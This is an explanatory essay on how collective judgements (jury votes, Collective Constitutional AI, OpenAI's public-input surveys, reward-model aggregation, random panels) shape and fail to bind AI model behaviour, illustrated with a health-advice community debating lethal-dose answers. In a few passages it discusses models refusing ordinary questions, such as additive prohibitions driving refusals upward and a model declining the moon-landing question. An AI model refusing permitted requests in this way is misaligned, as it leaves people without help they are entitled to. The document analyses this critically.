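Majority voting is a particular problem when the people at risk are a minority. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites research arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong about a statement that targets a group few raters belong to. In the DICES data, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had identifiable reasons for calling some conversations unsafe that the overall majority called safe. They suggest adding these reasons to the majority's standard, so that a concern shared within any group counts. This protects minorities from harms that others overlook, but if every group can add prohibitions and none can remove them, the model will refuse more and more questions, including those of the parent who needs a dose at night.

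For factual questions, a community can look for knowledge that most members lack. In 2017, the behavioural economist Dražen Prelec and his colleagues proposed asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and then choosing the answer that is more common than predicted. If 30% of jurors say that the herbal combination is dangerous, but jurors on average expected only 20% to say so, the community would choose "dangerous". The idea is that people who know a little-known fact usually also know that others don't.

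This doesn't help settle disagreements about values. If a fifth of members believe that a model should never state a lethal dose, their view may be more common than others expected, but that doesn't make it right or wrong. For such questions, the community could pay jurors for their time however they vote, and publish how the votes divided. Some jurors would then vote carelessly, but the others would no longer lose money for disagreeing with the majority.

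## How collective judgements are built into a model

A jury can find an answer harmful, but the model will keep giving that answer unless somebody changes the model. Developers have two main ways to build people's judgements into a model. They can turn those judgements into written rules and train the model to follow them, or they can train the model directly on people's choices between answers.

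### Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. During training, an AI model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices replace many that human raters would otherwise make.

The company normally writes the principles itself. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public could supply them. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, though not necessarily in race. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot study without this filter had produced poor data.

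The participants used Polis, a website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, and the participants submitted 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and anything offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They also removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything.

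To select from these statements, an algorithm first sorted the participants into two groups of people who voted alike. It then gave each statement s a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the probabilities that a member of each group agrees with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

Suppose the health-advice community divides into a group of 700 and a group of 300. A rule requiring the model to refuse questions about lethal doses has the support of 95% of the large group and 30% of the small one. That is 75.5% of all members, but the rule's score, which is the product of the two groups' support, is only 0.285. A rule requiring the model to say how sure it is has 70% support in both groups and scores 0.49, so it ranks higher despite having fewer supporters.

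*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the experiment is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, which requires about 85% support in each group. Selecting for consensus protects minorities, but it tends to leave out the questions on which people most need a decision. Neither of the health-advice rules would reach the required score, so the community would have no rule on lethal doses, and the model would fall back on vaguer principles or on its earlier training.

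The researchers arrived at the 0.723 cutoff by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They did not rank the principles, so the model had no set order of priority when two of them conflicted.

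### How the public's rules changed the model

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and more often encouraged good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
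|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two Elo ratings come from people who compared the models' answers. A gap of 22 points means that raters would choose one model over the other about 53% of the time. It is unclear which model the gap favours, because Huang and colleagues treat a higher score as more harmless in their discussion but label the same score "harmfulness" in their table of results.

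The clearest difference was in social bias. The model with the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The models also answered some sensitive questions differently. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer.

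None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. In early 2025, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. If the health-advice community adopted a rule on infant doses and paid for the training, it would therefore still have to test the model on infant doses to know whether the rule had worked.

In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

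### From Democratic Inputs to the Model Spec

OpenAI began with a grant programme in 2023. It gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The Inclusive.AI team was one of the ten.

Many teams found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that participants recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, which made them more supportive of how models behave. In every session, a team called Collective Dialogues found a small group who thought it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority voting produced results this group strongly opposed.

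Collective Dialogues describes a process designed to find proposals with support across political divides. Every guideline the process produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. But people who support a guideline may still disagree about whether a particular answer breaks it.

OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. The August 2025 survey that followed was about the same size, and OpenAI chose the prompts that participants saw. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially those that apply platform-wide. Limits on serious harm are mostly rules of this kind, so the public had the least influence over them.

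LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that participants preferred to allow erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI adopted neither preference. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that the survey could not reveal, such as whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. Such a review is sensible because participants had judged one conversation at a time, but it also means that the company decides when the public has overlooked something.

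A researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The AI model that helped to turn the rankings into proposed rules missed this. A health-advice model with the same oversight could treat a question from a person in crisis as an ordinary question about doses.

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published more of the participants' responses in *CoVal*. For each prompt, participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full collection has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of the criteria conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views. In a follow-up study, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria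 slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, so they predicted the group's preferences better than those of individuals.

Public input continued to have an advisory role in 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a feedback mechanism that the company is investing in. In October, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. A rule that the public proposes and OpenAI adopts may therefore take time to affect what users see.

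### AI-written consensus statements

Polis can only find agreement on statements that somebody has already written, whereas Google DeepMind's Habermas machine writes new ones. DeepMind's researchers described the system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, and a language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members criticise that draft, and the language model revises it.

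In trials in Britain, participants generally preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterwards. But the questions were about public policy, and DeepMind did not use the statements to train a model to behave differently.

The method could help the health-advice community find a compromise that nobody had thought of, such as giving infant doses freely but asking a follow-up question before discussing lethal ones. It could also produce a statement that everyone accepts because it is vague. Members who want the model to answer freely and members who want it to refuse could agree that it should "handle questions about lethal doses responsibly", and the developer would then have to decide what that meant. A community should therefore test a consensus statement on specific answers before adopting it.

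### What random selection does for low turnout

All these projects invited a limited number of people instead of waiting for volunteers. A randomly selected panel takes this further by giving everyone on a list the same chance of a seat. It doesn't need high turnout, because a fairly small random sample usually has the same majority view as the whole community. If 60% of members want warnings, a random panel of 101 will have a majority for them 97.9% of the time. Panels are much less reliable on close questions. If only 52% of members want warnings, that happens only about 66% of the time.

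Panel members also have more reason to study the question. If a policy is worth $50 to a small token holder, her vote in a token vote might be worth only half a cent, because it is so unlikely to decide the result. On a panel of 101 where each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, she has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote, so her vote is worth about $4. The community can also afford to pay 101 people for their time.

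Random selection may still produce a panel of people with free time or strong opinions if most of those invited decline. Organisers can balance a panel by age or income, but not by traits they haven't measured. They also have to draw from a list of people, because drawing tokens at random gives large holders more seats and drawing wallets favours anyone who has opened hundreds.

The organisers of a randomly selected council keep a good deal of power even if the selection is fair. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years and choose three AI constitutions. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to qualify for federal contracts. Members would first train for three months using material from experts in government and industry. AI companies, research organisations and members of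 the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions. The first council could not write constitutions itself, so if every candidate allowed a model to state lethal doses, the council could not choose one that forbade it. A hostile or careless briefing could also influence all 100 members.

### Why a reward model ranks answers by the Borda rule

The other route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which doesn't need written rules. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores each answer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly without straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

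The usual reward model assumes that the difference between two answers' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The model gives each answer a score, r, and uses the scores to predict which answers people will choose. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If people disagree because their values differ, one set of scores has to represent them all, so fitting the scores is also a way of counting votes.

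Halpern and colleagues set out a proof that fitting a program's scores to comparisons between answers gives the same ranking as the Borda rule, if there is enough data and the program can give each answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. If the prediction were too low, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means more predicted wins against the same rivals, so the scores rank answers by their total wins. When the comparisons come from complete rankings, that total is the Borda score.

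The rankings of the 40/35/25 blocs form a majority cycle. If 100 people compare each pair of options, answering freely wins 65 comparisons against warnings and 40 against refusal. Its total of 105 equals its Borda score. Warnings total 110 and refusal 85. The model therefore learns to rank warnings first, as the Borda rule would, without anyone at the company having to choose that rule. It does so even though 65% of people prefer a free answer to a warning.

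The best-fitting scores are about 0.07 for answering freely, 0.13 for warnings and −0.20 for refusal. They predict the actual votes badly:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Answering freely preferred to warnings | 65% | 48% |
| Warnings preferred to refusal | 75% | 58% |
| Refusal preferred to answering freely | 60% | 43% |

More data would not help, because no set of scores can match these votes. Answering freely would have to score 0.62 above warnings, warnings 1.10 above refusal, and refusal 0.41 above answering freely, which would put answering freely about 2.1 above itself.

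Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a more detailed reward model can make this problem worse. A model too crude to distinguish a warning from a refusal gives both the same score, which misses a real difference but avoids the cycle. A more detailed model can distinguish them, but it then has to fit contradictory comparisons. In tests on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

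The next stage of training can turn a small lead into a large one. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly the model pursues high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the health-advice model originally answered freely as often as it warned, and β is 50, a score gap of roughly 0.07 will make it warn about 29 times as often as it answers freely, which almost eliminates the option that 40% of members like best.

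Many developers simplify the data first by recording only the majority's choice for each pair. A 65–35 split then counts the same as a unanimous vote, and each answer's rank depends on how many rivals it beats. In the example, each policy beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three tie.

The Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers, which can protect minorities, but critics say it also rewards blandness. Bland health advice may be safer than blunt advice, or it may leave a parent unaware that a child needs to go to hospital.

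### How near-copies change the winner

Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the developer adds a second version of the free answer, and everyone ranks it just below the original. These are the new totals:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer freely | 105 | 205 |
| Warn | 110 | 145 |
| Refuse | 85 | 145 |
| Answer freely, reworded | – | 105 |

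Answering freely now wins by 205 to 145 because it gains 100 wins against its own copy, although nobody has changed their mind about any of the original answers. Even if people were evenly split between the two versions, rather than all preferring the original, each version would score 155 and still beat warnings.

A developer could do this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident. If the model that generates the candidate answers tends to answer freely, it will produce more versions of the free answer, and the reward model may treat their number as evidence of what people want.

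Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Someone has to define closeness for this to work. A program that compares wording would rate "Give 50 mg" and "Give 500 mg" as almost identical, even though the first could be the right dose for an infant and the second a dangerous one.

Reward models can also contradict unanimous preferences. In practice, a model uses one set of parameters to score every answer, so what it learns from one comparison affects its scores for other answers. Suppose everyone prefers a warning that includes an emergency number to the same warning without it, but in most other comparisons people choose the shorter answer. The model may learn to give shorter answers higher scores, including the warning without the number. Theorists have proved that such reversals can occur with simple reward models and with some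 more complex ones.

### What comparisons can't show

Like a ranking, a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to someone. Suppose two groups would get these benefits from the model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Share of people | Answer freely | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident users | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Vulnerable users | 40% | 0 | 1 |

If everyone picks the answer that benefits them more, answering freely wins by 60% to 40%, even though warnings have a higher average benefit (0.70, compared with 0.36). The reward model would get the same data if the confident users cared a great deal and the vulnerable users hardly at all.

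Theorists call the worst possible ratio of the best achievable benefit to the actual benefit "distortion". The ratio in this example is 1.9, but it can be much higher, depending on how reliably people choose the answer they prefer, measured by a number η. When η is small, people with a weak preference choose almost at random, so the size of a majority partly reflects how strongly its members feel. When η is large, people choose the same answer every time even if they prefer it only slightly, so the size of a majority no longer reflects how strongly they feel. Halpern and colleagues report that, for large η, the distortion of the standard method is at least about η and at most proportional to η². No method that gets a single comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

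One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, but two per person can, under fairly mild conditions. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. But these methods measure only the preferences of the people who answer, and vulnerable users may not be among them.

### Methods that avoid a single score

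Alternatively, the model can vary its answers. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no single answer or other mixture would beat on average in a majority vote. For the 40/35/25 blocs, the model would answer freely 50% of the time, warn 20% and refuse 30%. Warnings, which win under the Borda rule, get the smallest share. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it.

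Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole model. Developers train the model to produce answers that people would prefer to those of other versions of itself, without first reducing people's choices to scores. This achieves the lowest possible distortion, about η/2. Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, although near-copies still can. The randomness is a serious drawback for health advice, because the model would answer identical questions differently.

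Developers can also train several reward models, each for a different group or point of view. The system can then show users more than one answer, match the answer to the user's stated preferences, or combine the views in a consensus statement. This approach suits questions about taste and style better than questions about danger, since a person in crisis could choose the answer that states lethal doses.

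In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe methods that keep each person's preferences separate until the final step. In one method, the system estimates how each person would choose between two options on every question the model might face, then takes a vote on each question. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because the vote counts only which option each person prefers. Another method maximises total benefit but limits how much any person or group may lose. This could let the community rule out a policy that helped most users slightly but left vulnerable ones much worse off. The community would still have to decide which groups to protect and how much loss to allow. The paper's proofs also assume that a weighted sum of known features can represent each person's preferences.

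### Why a vote doesn't bind the model

Suppose the health-advice community votes for warnings and records the result on a blockchain. A smart contract can pay the developer from the community's treasury, but the model's parameters are on the developer's computers. The developer still has to retrain the model and replace the old version.

To be sure that the developer had done both, the community would need evidence of four things:

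- The developer started from the agreed model and trained it with the agreed data and rules.
- That training produced a particular set of parameters.
- The public service uses those parameters, with no hidden instructions or filters that change the answers.
- The resulting model actually gives warnings.

Trusted computing could in principle supply the first three. Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted computer can certify that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. Some trusted computers do this with secure hardware, which the community then has to trust. Others produce a mathematical proof that anyone can check quickly, but producing it takes much more computation than the original task, which is a serious obstacle when the task is training a large model.

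A certificate of this kind would prove that the developer ran the agreed training, but it can't establish the fourth, because the training might not have worked. The community would have to test the model's answers, preferably with questions that the developer hadn't seen. It could hold the developer's fee in a smart contract and release an instalment each time a pharmacist confirmed that the model still passed. This would give the developer a reason to comply, but the community would depend on the pharmacist's honesty, and the developer could decide to forgo the fee rather than comply.

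A community has more control if its members run the model themselves. In a network like Agora, where no participant has the whole model, members might be able to block an unwanted version if enough of them refuse to run their parts. But if anyone can download the complete model, a vote can't stop people from using an old version.

No large AI developer appears to have accepted a binding public vote on how its models behave. Allen and colleagues found in August 2026 that mainstream AI had yet to adopt decentralised governance in any real way. Anthropic's experiment produced a research model, and OpenAI's survey produced proposals that the company could reject. Even under Frazier's plan, developers would have no legal duty to adopt the council's constitutions and could give up the federal contracts instead. Facebook went further by promising to be bound by user votes if turnout exceeded 30%,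 but it was able to abolish the votes when turnout fell short.
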